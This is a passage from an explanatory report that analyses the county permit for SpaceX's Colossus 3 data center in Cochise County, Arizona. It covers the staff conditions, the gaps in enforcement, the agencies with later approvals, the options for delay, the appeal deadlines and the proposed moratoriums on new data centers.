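The code doesn't set a minimum number of factors for approval, so six out of ten doesn't guarantee it. Commissioners can give one factor more weight than the others, and "significant public protest" may result in a denial. Under the code's guidance on public input, major opposition may justify a recommendation to refuse, but it is also fair to ask whether the applicant made a reasonable effort to address people's concerns. Staff seem to have relied on the applicant's effort. A commissioner who relied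 on the opposition instead could vote no without rejecting any of the staff's technical findings.

Opponents could also cite the code's statement of purpose, which lets the county permit a special use only when the applicant can demonstrate that "potentially negative off-site impacts have been mitigated." Staff concede that nobody can fully mitigate the project's dust and noise. The county would probably answer that the code requires only adequate measures.

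### What the 13 conditions would enforce

If the commission adopts the conditions, they become "legally enforceable requirements," according to the county's project page, as quoted by Tucson Daily Brief. The table groups the main conditions by subject.

| Subject | What SpaceX would have to do, or could do | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Get letters from both cooperatives on available power and state approvals | Before each of the four phases | The county doesn't judge the grid itself |
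| Water | Drill no new wells for the campus anywhere in the basin, cool without groundwater, and stay under 15 acre-feet of routine use a year | For as long as the campus runs | Power plants that supply the campus |
| Fire | Get county approval for an emergency plan, and have a crew for electrical and battery fires | Plan before the first building permit, crew before the first batteries switch on | Batteries could arrive before the crew |
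| Wildlife | Survey the land, consult the state wildlife agency, and keep the Apache viewing area open | Surveys before any digging | No winter break and no buried power lines |
| Construction | Blast and drive piles only by day | During construction | Other work could continue all night |
| Public costs | Sign a development agreement with the supervisors | Before the first building permit | The parties haven't agreed on terms |
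| Land | Start with 747 acres, with staff able to add more | After approval | No second vote by the commission |

The power condition is hard to reconcile with the county's own rules, which require SpaceX to show that it can get enough power without hurting existing users. The conditions state that the county isn't judging whether the grid can handle the load, so in practice it would rely on the two cooperatives' assurances. The cooperatives know the grid far better than county planners do, but they would also be selling the power. The condition would be stronger if each letter had to name the power plants and supply contracts for that phase.

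The well ban may also have a gap. It covers new wells that would serve the data center, but if AEPCO drilled a well to cool a new gas plant next door, it could argue that the plant serves the whole grid. The county would also have trouble enforcing the permit against AEPCO, because AEPCO would not be the permit holder.

The condition on land is probably the easiest to challenge. Under the code, staff may approve an insubstantial change that fits the original notice to neighbors, but a substantial change outside that notice needs a new notice and a hearing before the commission. The proposed condition would let staff approve more land as long as this didn't make things noticeably worse for neighbors, and "an increase in Project acreage" would not by itself count as a material change. But SpaceX's current site is 81% larger than the one in the notice.

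Adding land would also let SpaceX build more. If SpaceX may cover half of the site, another 604 acres would let it cover about 300 more acres. The condition's limit on harm to neighbors might prevent that, but staff would decide whether it does. A neighbor could reasonably ask a court whether a permit condition can replace a hearing that the code requires, but the ruling is hard to predict.

### Which document would hold each promise

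| Promise | What would make it binding | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| No new wells, and no groundwater for cooling | Permit | In the staff conditions |
| An emergency plan and a fire crew | Permit | In the staff conditions |
| A fire district contract, and training for local responders | Emergency plan or development agreement | SpaceX accepted both in its November letter |
| An independent traffic review | Added permit condition or development agreement | SpaceX offered it in the same letter |
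| Paying for roads and emergency services | Development agreement | The county has an outline |
| $3.6 billion in grid upgrades | Electric service agreement | Under negotiation |
| Bill cuts of 10–40% | Electric service agreement | Under negotiation, with no guarantee from SSVEC |
| $260 million and $200 million a year for cooperative members | Electric service agreement | Under negotiation |
| Financial security for the cooperatives | Electric service agreement | Under negotiation |
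| 1,000 permanent jobs and 5,500 construction jobs | Nothing so far | Estimates by SpaceX |
| A 20% cut in residents' property taxes | Nothing, since local bodies set the rates | SpaceX's representative said it at a meeting |
| No gas turbines and no power plant on the site | Possibly the permit, because the application proposes neither | SpaceX said it by email |

Mayes's complaint that no enforceable agreement covered any of SpaceX's promises was correct on 3 December, when the company had neither a permit nor a power contract. Approval with the staff conditions would make the promises about water on the campus and fire enforceable, but not the promises about money.

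The money SpaceX has promised cooperative members would come through the electric service agreement. The application makes the bill cuts subject to "funding limitations." The cooperatives could enforce the agreement, but a household that got a smaller cut than it expected probably couldn't sue SpaceX. Members who want a guaranteed minimum need the cooperatives to negotiate one before signing the agreement.

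The development agreement could include many of the local promises. Its goal, according to the county's outline, is a project that "pays for itself." Besides settling who pays for roads and emergency services, it could cover local hiring, fire trucks and the benefits Willcox wants. The supervisors would negotiate and approve the agreement, and the commission isn't voting on it. Residents who want something in it need to persuade the supervisors too, ideally before the board and SpaceX agree on terms.

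Neighboring Pima County got written pledges for Project Blue, a data center campus that Tucson Electric Power has agreed to supply, only after the project was approved, which CALÓ News dates to June 2025. That December, Scott (2025) thanked county staff in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* for negotiating an "enforceable document" with the developer. Some of its terms had been meant for an agreement with the City of Tucson, which then refused to annex the site. This supports the Cochise supervisors' view that a county can approve a project first and get the details in writing later. Cochise County would also have good leverage, since SpaceX couldn't get a building permit until it signed.

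The commission could easily make the promise about gas turbines binding now by banning all power generation on the site except the standby generators. Without a ban, adding a power plant to the campus would probably be a big enough change to require a new hearing, but staff would first decide whether it was. If SpaceX means what it said, the ban wouldn't interfere with its plans, and it would address the concern that Memphis raised for residents.

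### What happens if SpaceX breaks a condition

If a permit condition is violated, county staff must first act to correct the violation. If that fails, the commission can hold a public hearing and change or revoke the permit. Staff can also revoke a building permit if the application contained a false statement about something important. SpaceX couldn't use a building until the building passed a final inspection, and by then SpaceX would have to have met all the conditions of that building's permit.

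The inspection is the most useful of these because the county could make SpaceX wait to switch on expensive computers. Once the campus is running, the county's main threat is to revoke the permit, and it is hard to believe it would do that for anything short of a disaster. If SpaceX used 20 acre-feet of water in a year instead of 15, the commission would hardly close a $50 billion campus over the extra 5. A fee in the development agreement for each acre-foot over the cap would be a smaller but much more credible threat.

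The county's record is not very reassuring. At the February work session, supervisors asked whether anyone was properly checking the landscaping that the owner of an existing solar project had promised. Christine McLachlan, the county's development director, acknowledged that the rules could include clearer ways to enforce such conditions. Water use and battery safety are harder to check than landscaping. Water utilities and environmental groups told the Federation of American Scientists that they lacked standard reports from individual data centers, which they would need to compare actual water use with a developer's promises.

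### Who decides after the commission

The next table draws on lists of later approvals that SpaceX and Antenori have given, and adds other agencies with a role.

| Who | What they would review | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Supervisors | Development agreement, and any appeal | To sign, which would block the first building permit |
| County staff | Emergency plan, drainage, land clearing and building plans | Plans that break county rules or the permit |
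| SSVEC and AEPCO | Electric service agreement, then each phase | To sell power, or to connect a phase |
| Arizona Corporation Commission | Electric service agreement, and the sites of large power plants and lines | Retail power for the campus, or a particular plant or route |
| State transportation department | Entrance on U.S. 191 | An unsafe entrance |
| State environmental agency | Dust, stormwater, air quality and hazardous materials | Work or equipment that breaks pollution rules |
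| State water department | Groundwater rights for larger wells | Pumping without a right |
| Defense Department | The campus's batteries, if SpaceX submits them | Probably nothing directly, though the county could act on its findings |
| Arizona Game and Fish Department | Wildlife surveys and plans | Nothing, since its role is to advise |

A refusal in most of these reviews would not end the project. If the state rejects an entrance, for example, SpaceX can redesign it. Staff have even less discretion over building permits. Under the zoning code, they must issue a permit when the plans follow the rules and break no other law. Neither the size of the campus nor public opposition would be grounds for refusal.

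Only the supervisors, the cooperatives and the Corporation Commission could realistically stop the whole campus. Of these, only the supervisors would have much reason to consider the neighbors, and they would be negotiating over costs at the same time.

### What a delay would add

A delay of about five weeks would be enough to correct the notice. The code requires at least 15 days' notice before a hearing, so the county could notify the neighbors of all 1,351 acres and still hear the case in January, when the commission would normally meet on the 13th. Residents would have time to read the new application, and the commission could tighten the conditions on land, turbines and wells.

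SpaceX is right that a short delay would not produce a power contract or finish the state's reviews. The delay would also put the April start at some risk, because an appeal of a January decision could take until late April.

Waiting for every state and federal review would give the commission much better information but take much longer. Approving only the first phase might provide some of the same benefit. The code lets the commission impose "reasonable requirements" and time limits, so it could probably allow the first 1.5 GW and make SpaceX return for approval of the other 4.5 GW. By then, commissioners would know how loud the fans were and whether the cooperatives had found the power. However, SpaceX would be less certain about the full campus, and the cooperatives would find it harder to plan power lines for it.

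In March, right after backing the data center rules 9–0, the commission voted 5–4 to ask the supervisors to start the process for a 120-day pause on new data centers, according to minutes from the Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission (2026). John Benedict, who proposed the pause, wanted rules in place first and then time to improve them with expert advice. Another member, Neil Tucker, thought hysteria was driving much of the public comment. Randall Limbach, who voted for the pause, died eight days later. If the other members are still serving, they would be split 4–4 based on their March votes, leaving whoever took Limbach's seat to break the tie. That is only a rough guide to 9 December, since a member could favor a general pause and still like this project.

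### Appeals to the supervisors

The deadline for appeals is still 15 days under the Cochise County Board of Supervisors' *Zoning Ordinance 25-19* (2025), so anyone appealing a 9 December decision must file by 24 December. The applicant can appeal, and so can any person "aggrieved in any manner" by the decision. An appeal must include a fee, a full statement of what the commission got wrong and, for any new evidence, an explanation of why the commission didn't see it. Residents could fairly say that the county posted the new application only six days before the hearing.

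SpaceX can also appeal to the supervisors, who could overturn a refusal by the commission or remove a condition the company disliked. If the company did not appeal, it would have 30 days from the approval to accept the conditions in writing, or the permit would lapse.

The supervisors must schedule a hearing within 60 days of an appeal and decide within 90. If an appeal were filed on 24 December, they would have until 24 March to decide, just before SpaceX wants to start building. They can uphold, reverse or change the commission's decision, or send the case back once for more evidence.

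Sending the case back to the commission can take months, as it did for a much smaller project. In September 2025 the commission failed to approve an RV park on Hereford Road. The supervisors returned the case in November, and the commission heard it again in March 2026. It then backed the park 7–2, with 24 spaces instead of 30, but the case still had to go back to the supervisors. A similar delay would keep SpaceX from starting in April.

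Opponents of Colossus 3 would be appealing to the three supervisors, who have already signed a letter warning against delay. An appeal might still be worth filing, because the supervisors would have to state the facts and law behind their decision, giving a court something specific to review.

### Mayes and the new utility commissioners

Mayes has no permit to grant or refuse. She told the town hall that her office enforces the state's environmental, air quality and nuisance laws, but that she did not have more power than Antenori, "especially on the front end," Tucson Daily Brief reported. Her office could sue if the campus polluted the air illegally or became a nuisance, but mostly after something had gone wrong, as it did with the Riverview dairy. She could also challenge the power contract in court, as she did with the one for Project Blue.

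Unless the negotiations finish very soon, any contract for Colossus 3 will reach the Corporation Commission after Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill take two of its five seats in January. If both opposed the contract, they would need one more vote to reject it. Both attended Mayes's town hall, which shows interest in the project but not how they would vote.

### The bill to pause new data centers

Mayes's office will help draft a bill for a statewide pause, but the three lawmakers who represent Cochise County may not give it much support, since they want the commission to approve Colossus 3.

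Even if the bill passed, it might come too late to affect this project. Most Arizona laws take effect about three months after the legislative session ends, usually in late summer or autumn. A law can take effect immediately only if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it and the governor signs it. Without that majority, SpaceX could build for months before the pause began, even if the commission waited until January to approve the permit.

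The effect of a pause would depend as much on its wording as on its date. A pause on new county permits would not affect Colossus 3 if the project already had one. A pause on building permits could still stop the later phases, although Arizona courts generally protect a developer who already has a building permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it.

Counties can also pause new data centers themselves. Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 in September to do so for 120 days, according to *Pima County halts new data centers for 120 days* (De Leon, 2026). They wanted time to finish new zoning rules and consider the effects on public health. Cochise County's supervisors never took up the pause that their commission recommended in March. State law requires a county to show that not pausing would overload its water and sewer systems or endanger public health or safety, and county staff said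 in April that neither was the case. At that point the county had no data center application to assess.
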